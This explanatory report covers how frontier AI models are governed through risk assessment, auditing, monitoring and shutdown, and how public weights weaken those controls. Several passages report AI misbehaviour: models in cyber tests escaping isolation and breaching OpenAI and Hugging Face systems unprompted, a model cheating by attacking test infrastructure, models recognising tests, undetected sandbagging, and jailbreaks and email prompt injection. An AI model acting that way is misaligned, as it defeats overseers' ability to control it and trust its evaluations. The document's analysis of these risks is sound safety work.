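# Risk assessment, auditing, monitoring and shutdown of frontier AI models, and what changes when model weights are public

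## The four tools and the control they rely on

Most proposals for governing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, rely on four tools. Before releasing a model, the developer assesses what it could do. Outsiders audit the model and the developer's work. After release, somebody monitors how people use the model, and if the risk is higher than expected, the developer restricts it, goes back to an earlier version or shuts it down. These tools are easiest to apply when the model stays on computers its developer controls. A growing number of very capable models reach the public as files that anyone can download and keep, which makes some of the tools less effective and others almost useless.

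### Frontier models, weights and hosting

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early and detailed version of the scheme. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one that learned from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks) that could severely threaten public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The definition includes models that "could" be dangerous because many of the proposed duties apply before anyone knows whether a model is. As a rough first marker, the paper suggests the amount of computation used in training, with about 10^26 arithmetic operations as a possible threshold. Some of its authors would have preferred to define the frontier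 by new and broad capabilities, without reference to danger.

In 2023 they judged that no deployed model had yet reached the dangerous level, but that judgement is now less certain. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

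A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A program uses these numbers to turn a user's text into an answer, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it through further training. Weights are files that cost very little to copy, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest models need more than a home computer to run, but running a finished model is still vastly cheaper than developing one, so far more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one.

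With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or contracts for. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and every request passes through systems the developer controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Users run the model themselves or pay a hosting company to run it, and the developer may not know who they are.

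### Why rules on use looked insufficient

Many of the AI rules in force or under discussion in 2023 set conditions for using AI in particular settings, such as law enforcement or safety-critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules were worth having but expected them to miss some of the most serious risks, for three reasons.

They called one the unexpected capabilities problem, meaning that developers cannot reliably predict, or even detect, everything a general-purpose model can do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. Other researchers dispute this, but the argument does not depend on sudden jumps. Nobody can test every task a general-purpose model might perform, and users can give it new abilities after release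 by training it on new data, connecting it to tools or finding better ways to prompt it. Telling a language model to reason step by step, for example, improved its problem solving. Years after OpenAI first deployed its language model GPT-3, a user found that an odd string of characters made it malfunction. Rules for hospitals or power plants do not cover an ability that nobody has noticed and that any user might trigger.

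Even a known danger is hard to contain once people are using the model, a difficulty called the deployment safety problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusal, which is called jailbreaking. Attackers also hide instructions in material that a model reads. For example, an email to an AI assistant may contain text that tells the assistant to send out its user's private data. The harm often depends on facts outside the conversation, since the same skill at persuasive writing can serve a company's internal newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

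Rules on use also depend on a regulator being able to reach whoever must follow them. The proliferation problem is that a model's capabilities spread, through publication, theft or imitation, to criminals and hostile governments who will ignore the rules. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and two years later another group published a model of similar ability. NVIDIA, the chip company, published StyleGAN, which generates photorealistic faces, and fake social media accounts used its pictures the same year. These examples may not be typical, and some of the spreading did good. A model can also be stolen before its release, so rules that start at deployment are too late to prevent this.

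The case assumes that few can afford to build frontier models. If millions of people could build them, the white paper says, more effort should go into regulating use and protecting against dangerous uses. It also warns that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and that relying on industry expertise could bias the rules towards industry. The same concern applies to the white paper, because several of its authors worked for companies that sell access to hosted models.

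### Four standards and the tools that follow from them

To address these problems, Anderljung and colleagues proposed four safety standards. Developers should thoroughly assess a model's risks, including its dangerous capabilities and its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. They should have outside experts scrutinise the model. They should follow standard protocols that base how a model is released on its assessed risk. After release, they should watch for new information about the model and respond to it.

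Risk assessment and auditing respond to the unexpected capabilities problem. A model may have abilities that nobody has noticed, so somebody has to search for them, preferably not just the developer, who has a product to launch. No search is complete and safeguards fail in use, so the assessment needs revisiting and the released model needs monitoring. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested repeating a light version of the assessment at regular intervals, for example every three months, and before each large update. Monitoring is useful only if the developer can act on what it finds, so the paper also asked developers to keep the "legal and technical ability to quickly roll back deployed models", which here means replacing a released model with an earlier version for all its users.

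The release protocols connect the tools to one another and sort models into four grades. A model in the lowest grade poses no severe risk and needs no extra restriction. A model in the highest grade still poses a severe risk that the developer cannot confidently reduce, so it stays unreleased and the developer should consider deleting it. The remedies for the grades in between are mostly ones that a host must carry out, such as checking customers' identities, limiting further training and forbidding certain applications. Under the protocols, a model whose tests are inconclusive would be monitored carefully for a period such as 12 months, after which it could move to the lowest grade. This does not work for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot withdraw it if a problem emerges during that period.

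The paper itself addresses this reliance on control. To keep rollback possible, it gives the example of not publishing weights "until doing so appears sufficiently safe", and a footnote adds that changes to how people can use a model may be possible only if the model has not yet spread. The paper calls open release potentially an important public good, and compares the delay to security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the affected company has a patch. The comparison is loose because a patch removes the flaw, whereas a dangerous ability stays in the weights however long the developer waits. The delay instead gives people time to test the model and prepare defences. Three years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise observed that many safety protocols assume a developer who can restrict access, monitor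 use or roll a release back.

Rollback can cause problems even when a model is hosted. Anderljung and colleagues advise against using a frontier model where its sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, unless robust measures guard against that. An example would be a hospital system that cannot run without the model.

### How much agreement there was in 2023

The white paper cites an expert survey as evidence that its standards had support. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked people in the field about 50 statements on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should do. They invited 92 people in spring 2023 and 51 replied, 25 of them from AI companies and most of the rest from academia and civil society.

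Of these 51 respondents, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that the companies should take each of three measures: assessing risks before deployment, commissioning third-party audits before deploying powerful models, and closely monitoring deployed systems and their uses. The item closest to shutdown, the fourth tool, was that companies should have and practise an emergency plan, which might include restricting access or switching systems off. It averaged 1.6 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support was weaker for the statement that companies should not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate sufficient safety. It averaged 1.3, and 13.7% disagreed, one of the highest shares for any item.

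There are three reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. The survey team chose people with a record in the safety and governance of advanced AI, and admits that it probably favoured experts it already knew. The team also suspects that the abstract wording raised agreement, since it is easier to favour an audit when the survey does not specify who performs it or what the auditor may see. Finally, Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the white paper, helped run the survey, and at least seven of their co-authors answered it. The 98% figures show that people close to the problem had settled on much the same list by May 2023, but they do not independently support the white paper or show that the practices work.

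### The powers that make up developer control

Developer control is the practical power, after releasing a model, to see how people use it, refuse users, change its safeguards and withdraw it. These are separate powers, and the four tools rely on different ones.

A host can see how its model is used, because requests and answers pass through its systems, and it can scan them for signs of abuse. It can identify users by asking for names, payment details or company records. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists such "know your customer" checks among the measures that release through an API allows. The host can also refuse or limit users by closing accounts or capping the number of requests. It can change safeguards, for example by adding a filter after someone finds a new jailbreak. It can also replace the model with another version or withdraw it.

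In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) oppose publishing the weights of frontier models. They give a similar list of powers, with the qualification that the developer loses these powers over each copy that somebody downloads. A company that publishes weights and also runs the model on its own service keeps every power over the service, but a user it blocks there can download a copy and continue using the model.

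| Power | Tools that need it | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| See use | Monitoring; repeat risk assessments that draw on real use | Nothing for downloaded copies; the developer still sees its own service |
| Identify users | Monitoring, to trace abuse; restriction, to block the right person | At most a record of who downloaded from an official source |
| Refuse or limit users | Restriction; any risk assessment that approves release to selected users only | Nothing once a person has a copy |
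| Change safeguards | Restriction; risk assessments and audits that call for a fix | The developer can publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| Replace the model | Rollback | The developer can recommend another version; the old one stays in circulation |
| Withdraw the model | Shutdown | Download sites can delete their copies; private copies keep working |

Public weights affect risk assessment and auditing least, since a developer can do both before release, while it still holds the only copy. But their conclusions lose some of their value. An assessment may find that a model is acceptable with a certain filter in place, and an auditor may approve it on condition that the developer watches for a certain kind of abuse, but both findings depend on the model being hosted. Monitoring and shutdown depend on control throughout. Deleting a model from download sites deters many casual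 wrongdoers, Bengio and colleagues note, but a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere, and no one can roll back all the copies that exist.

The losses of control also come together with the benefits of open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats Kapoor and colleagues' list of five properties that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, and the developer's inability to rescind access or to monitor use. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines so that no patient record leaves the building is deliberately keeping its use out of the developer's view.

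### Control by degrees

Keeping weights private does not guarantee all six powers. Theft would end most of them at once. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Outsiders can also gain access to a model without taking its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how outsiders reportedly reached a restricted model by guessing its location. In such a case, the developer has failed to refuse a user, but it still runs the model and can close the route.

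A developer that licenses a model to a partner gives up some control over it and keeps some. Google sells versions of its Gemini models that run on a customer's own premises. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes an arrangement in which the customer's data stays on site and the model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are designed to keep even the hardware's owner from seeing what is inside. This presumably makes the weights harder to copy. Google also offers a fully disconnected version on hardware that it supplies, according to Sambi (2026), a vice president at the company. Without an outside connection, Google cannot monitor use live or shut the model down remotely.

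Anthropic described such a loss in court in April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said that once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, it has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". As Newsday explained, Anthropic was fighting the government's attempt to brand it a supply chain risk, and saying that it cannot manipulate the model inside classified networks helped its case. If this description is right, Anthropic gave up monitoring and shutdown for one customer without publishing any weights.

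The leak of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, shows how quickly a developer can lose what control it has over a model. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. It could then identify users and refuse them, but it could not see what they did with their copies. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms, and Meta could no longer control who got them. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a member of the message board 4chan had shared them as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders fetch pieces from one another.

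Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its way of sharing models with researchers. It appeared to be sending takedown requests, and at least one repository on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. Such requests work when the company hosting the files complies, but a torrent has no central store to delete from. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had tried to prevent the spread and what it had done to track the copies. They acknowledged that open access lets a larger community find and fix flaws, but argued that, at least at that stage, developers could update and control centralised models more effectively. The misuse they attributed to LLaMA itself was mild, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and their warnings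 about fraud and cybercrime were predictions, so the episode is evidence of loss of control but hardly any evidence of severe harm.

Researchers at Stanford had meanwhile made a chatbot called Alpaca by training LLaMA further on the outputs of an OpenAI model, for less than $600. They soon took it offline over its cost and safety, which they could do because they were hosting it. But the code and instructions for making another remained on GitHub, and anyone could still download LLaMA.

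## Assessing risk before a hosted model is released

Before releasing a hosted model, a developer tries to find out what harm the model could do and whether the planned safeguards reduce that harm enough. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, first proposed policies for doing this in 2023. Twenty companies have promised to write one since a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and California now requires large developers to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies.

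The steps for assessing risk before a hosted model is released resemble ordinary risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve company policies on 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

### Who could cause which harm

The developer starts with threat models, which describe how a particular kind of person could cause severe harm with the model's help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, lists three catastrophes that hackers might cause: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial systems costing billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI's staff considered whether the model would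 reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need. They also considered cases in which no user is malicious but the model itself breaks into systems without permission.

The later steps depend heavily on these descriptions. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many stages, so it worries less about a single bad answer getting through and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow an attacker down. If one answer could supply the missing step, those safeguards would protect much less than they appear to.

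METR found that these policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some also cover persuasion, models that copy themselves across servers, or models that deceive their developers. A short list lets testers study each threat closely, but they may not test at all for harms left off it. Meta's policy covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation, automated research and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

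The developer also has to choose what to compare the model with. In its threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from the model with the help they would get from tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline stops the standard from slipping each time somebody releases a slightly more dangerous model. Comparing the model with what people can already use measures its marginal risk, which matters most when the weights will be public.

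### Drawing out what the model can do

Testers then look for the abilities that each threat model requires. To find the most the model can do, they switch off filters, provide software tools, allow long runs and count the best of several attempts. They may also test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. Without this effort, called elicitation, testers can mistake a refusal for inability. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to elicitation.

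Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They take fewer resources than other tests, are quick to repeat and allow comparison between models. For one of its biology benchmarks, OpenAI had scientists write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves, insert errors and ask what had gone wrong. Twelve experts with doctorates answered the same 156 questions as a human baseline. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as its reference score, and Astra scored 48.4%. This is good evidence that Astra knows things that experts learn through laboratory work, but it does not show whether a novice using the model could carry out that work.

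An uplift trial gets closer to answering that question. One group of people attempts a task with the model, another attempts it without, and researchers compare the results. METR notes that Anthropic ran such trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These trials are expensive and slow. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, a large one may finish after the model has been replaced, and researchers can't ethically ask participants to make the actual weapon. Benchmarks are therefore better for frequent screening, and trials are better when benchmark results are worrying but hard to interpret.

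Testers can assess hacking more directly than dangerous biology, because a model can attack real software in a laboratory. For biology, they use harmless stand-ins. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model predicted how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses would let a virus enter the cells of various mammals. The laboratory measurements came from particles that could not reproduce. OpenAI acknowledges that this task is less relevant to a threat than designing a new virus would be.

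Elicitation can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cyber tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident led OpenAI to pause some training and tighten its test environments.

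### Testing how reliably it behaves

Besides testing what a model can do when asked, developers need to know how often it does things nobody asked for. They can test this by giving the model an opportunity to misbehave. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult or impossible hacking exercises, with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI reports that in the updated version of this test, with production safeguards against hacking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 59.6% of cases and its successor, Astra, never did.

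The other way is to have the model redo ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra repeat more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and a monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are realistic, but serious misbehaviour is so rare that even a large test yields few cases. When OpenAI ran the same kind of test on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, there were 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks, against 66 for its predecessor. Traps produce many more cases, but in artificial conditions, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A few days after publishing Astra's results, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

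### Capability thresholds and safety cases

The developer next compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it has promised to add protections or hold back release. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include such thresholds. The table gives three companies' thresholds for biological weapons. Those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are as METR recorded them in December 2025, and Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

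| Company | Threshold | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in making known threats. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model with suitable equipment can do all the work without people | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | A heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections |
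| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons; or a substitute for the rare experts that new weapons require | Existing protections stay or improve; for new weapons, they extend to more uses |

The thresholds are described in words, so someone has to decide which test scores correspond to them. For most of its tests of the Critical level in biology, OpenAI set provisional markers after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that this was difficult. OpenAI also uses judgement when applying the markers. It treated GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna as High even though each fell short of two of the four markers for that level. Judgement led to a more cautious result in this case, but it could equally lead to a less cautious one.

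Fixed thresholds commit a company before it has a finished product to sell, and let outsiders see whether it kept its word. Case-by-case judgement copes better with new kinds of evidence and with tests that have become too easy. Anthropic has moved from fixed thresholds towards case-by-case judgement. Its first policy, of September 2023, matched levels of model ability with required protections and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a model that can automate AI research, holds a significant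 lead, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. The competitive argument is serious, but the company that wants to release a model also judges whether its rivals would carry on. Outsiders can check whether a company broke a threshold much more easily than whether it misjudged its rivals.

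Anthropic now asks for what it calls a strong argument instead of a fixed list of protections. This is close to a safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough by breaking that claim into smaller ones and supporting each with evidence. For known biological weapons, the claim in Anthropic's recommendations is that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, either by using the company's products or by stealing the weights. Supporting this claim will probably take evidence that attackers cannot reliably get around the model's restrictions, as well as precautions against opportunistic theft. If the security evidence fails, the claim is unsupported even if the filters work well.

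The argument can also change as models improve. At first, a developer may be able to argue that a model will not sabotage it simply by showing that the model lacks the skill. Once the model has the skill, the developer needs restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's inclinations. This flexibility is useful, but a company can also write a persuasive case for a decision it has already made. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration for its training runs and acknowledged the difficulty of making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

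### Safeguards, residual risk and the decision

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer tests its safeguards by attacking them. Testers try to get forbidden help from the model, first with its trained refusals alone and then with filters and account checks added. They also measure how much legitimate work the safeguards block, since a filter that stops every question about viruses would block dangerous questions but also ones that hospital staff need answered.

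The risk that remains after this is called residual risk. A number would express it most clearly, but there is little data to calculate one from because the harms in question are rare or have never happened. Anthropic has committed to analysing the remaining risk for each threat model, giving an overall assessment and explaining whether the benefits justify the risk. OpenAI puts the evidence into a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

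The company's leaders decide whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, they can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and a separate trust must also approve. Outside evaluators can inform these decisions but do not make them.

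The last step is to decide when to do the next assessment. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Doing both makes sense because regular assessments catch gradual changes in how people use a model, and assessments at each release catch sudden jumps in ability.

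### GPT-6 Astra, from test result to release

OpenAI's release of Astra shows how these steps fit together. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model, then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

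OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. But OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version, described in *Path to Astra* (2026), from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

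Experts at OpenAI then had Astra attack real software. They supervised for safety but gave it no hints. Astra, which could run up to 64 helper agents, took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

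The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system are also too few to count clearly as "many" critical systems. OpenAI nevertheless decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, its first model to do so. This cautious reading of the evidence required the company to protect the model during development as well as after release. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools and paused work that did not yet comply.

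To test the safeguards, OpenAI used attacks that other models had written to get around the refusals of earlier GPT models. Without external filters, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber-related attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could still try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.915^*n*, or about 59% for ten. Real attempts are not independent, and these attacks were unusually difficult, but the calculation shows why a developer would not rely on refusals alone. For the released model, OpenAI added a fast filter that picks out conversations about biology or hacking, a second model that reads these and blocks dangerous answers, and restrictions on suspicious accounts.

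OpenAI used the equivalent of at least 200,000 hours of computing on an A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks that worked against the whole system. The searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch.

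OpenAI began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying users within days, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. It first gave access to the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to vetted defenders. The company also warned that its monitoring could miss misbehaviour, or stop it only after the harm was done. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was at the time rewriting the framework it used to make the release decision.

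### How assessments go wrong

Testers can miss an ability because the test measures something else. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred that there was only one, because the name of a setting in the test software contained "single_true". The finished version scored 0%, below its predecessor's 7.6%. An unexpected clue can inflate a score, and a stronger model's score of zero may reflect a problem with the test as much as a lack of skill. OpenAI has retired this test.

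Models can also recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the developer will get a misleadingly good result. In the repeated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed such suspicion 8.83% of the time, against 0.75% in the original work. Several models had done the original work, so the difference may be due partly to Astra itself and not only to the artificial setting. OpenAI checked whether suspicion explained GPT-6 Sol's good results by removing every task in which any of the models compared had expressed it. GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, almost the same reduction as with those tasks included.

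That check covers only suspicion that a model writes down. Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. In one comparison, it followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test on purpose, known as sandbagging, it could do so without being detected. This doesn't show that the model is inclined to sandbag, since it was following instructions, but it means that monitoring the reasoning cannot rule sandbagging out. The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor it released in November. Mowshowitz expects future versions always to recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course.

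An assessment that was accurate on the day of release can become outdated as users find better prompts and tools. The risk also depends on access rules. The same underlying model, Astra, completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration attack under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

Finally, testers may not have enough time. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The delay to Astra suggests that a company will still wait when the evidence is alarming enough. But OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models less than three weeks after Astra, and the GPT-6.2 models by late November. Staff therefore had to assess three rounds of models in under three months. Human trials are slow and hard to fit into such a schedule.

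### What the assessment takes for granted

A decision to release a hosted model relies on the safeguards staying on. OpenAI found that Astra was capable of serious attacks, but judged the risk acceptable because refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring limited the public's access to that ability. Test results with the filters off are a better guide to what someone who had the weights could do by running the model without filters.

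It also assumes that people will use the set-up that the developer tested. Even a host does not fully control which set-up people use. OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour does not cover one of its older programming interfaces, and for some requests through a newer one, it cannot link the steps of a task or pause the task automatically. But OpenAI decides which products to build on the model. It launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, on 29 September, and could add an assessment of them to the card.

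The developer must be able to repeat the assessment and act on the result. OpenAI corrected a wrongly configured health test 19 days after releasing Astra, and reran updated versions of several behaviour tests. If any of these tests had revealed a serious problem, the company could have tightened the filters for every user of its service.

Above all, the developer assumes that it can undo a mistake by restricting or withdrawing the model. That option makes it more reasonable to release a model on incomplete evidence. However, withdrawal only prevents further use of the model, and an attack program that somebody has already written with its help can still be used.

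## Assessing risk when the weights will be public

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can run the same tests as the developer of a hosted model but cannot count on the same safeguards. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and account checks, train the copy further or connect it to new tools. The developer therefore has to assess both the version it publishes and every version others could make from it.

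### One model on both sides of a limit

Suppose, as an invented example, that people attempt some serious attack 1,000 times a year and that 0.1% of attempts succeed with existing tools, or one a year. A new model would raise the success rate to 0.5%, adding four successes a year. If the developer hosts the model behind safeguards that block its help in 95% of attempts, only 50 attempts benefit and the expected addition falls to 0.2. A developer with a limit of one extra success a year could release this hosted model. If it published the weights and attackers removed the safeguards, the model would again add four successes a year, four times the limit.

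The calculation is *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (1 − *s*), where *N* is the number of attempts, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with the model, and *s* is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. Publishing the weights can push *s* towards zero even though the model's abilities stay the same.

Some attackers would use the published version with its safeguards intact. If a share *r* of attempts used a version without safeguards, the addition would be 4 × (1 − 0.95 × (1 − *r*)), which passes the limit of one when *r* reaches about 21%. So the developer has to estimate how many attackers could get such a version.

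Tse and colleagues divide the people who might try to get around a model's safeguards into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers can adjust a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and a few well-resourced groups have money, data and expertise comparable to the original developer's. One professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so a safeguard may protect very little even if hardly anyone can remove it. The largest models are an exception for now, because running or retraining them takes so much computing power that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups.

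Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data undid some of a model's safety training. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own records could therefore make the model less safe.

The difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them seems to grow as models get bigger. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions on knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry, as well as hacking. The models came from two open-weight families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Larger models showed more dangerous ability once the safeguards were gone, as one would expect, because a small model has little dangerous ability for a safeguard to hold back. Tests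 of the published version therefore become a worse guide to the real risk as open models improve.

### Testing for the worst case

Worst-case testing measures the most that a capable outsider could get from the weights. Testers modify the model as such an outsider might, then measure what it can do. Developers of hosted models already do part of this when they test a version that does not refuse requests. With public weights, testers also need to check whether further training would give the model abilities it lacked at release.

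The result depends on who the imagined outsider is, because a state laboratory could do much more with the same weights than a student with one graphics card. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would write this description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise, a developer could get a reassuring result by assuming a weak attacker, and nobody could sensibly compare its results with another company's.

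A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but even a well-designed test can't show that it lacks one, because someone with more money or a better method might succeed where the testers failed. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, made this point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, and added that he did not expect any amount of investment to solve the problem soon. Tests of hosted models have the same limitation, but the developers of those models can respond when someone finds a better method. Public weights remain available while training methods and tools improve, so testers are in effect trying to predict what people will be able to do with the model in later years.

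### What a release adds

A very capable model can still add little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the debate about open models should focus on this added, or marginal, risk, and sets out six steps for estimating it. The analyst first describes the threat and the attacker, then the risk that exists without open models, and then the defences already in place. The next two steps are to examine the evidence that open models add to the risk and to assess how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

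Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had made society less safe, but not that the six were wrong. Studies of biological risk, for example, had shown that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information was already on the internet. Two studies from early 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to such information compared with an internet search.

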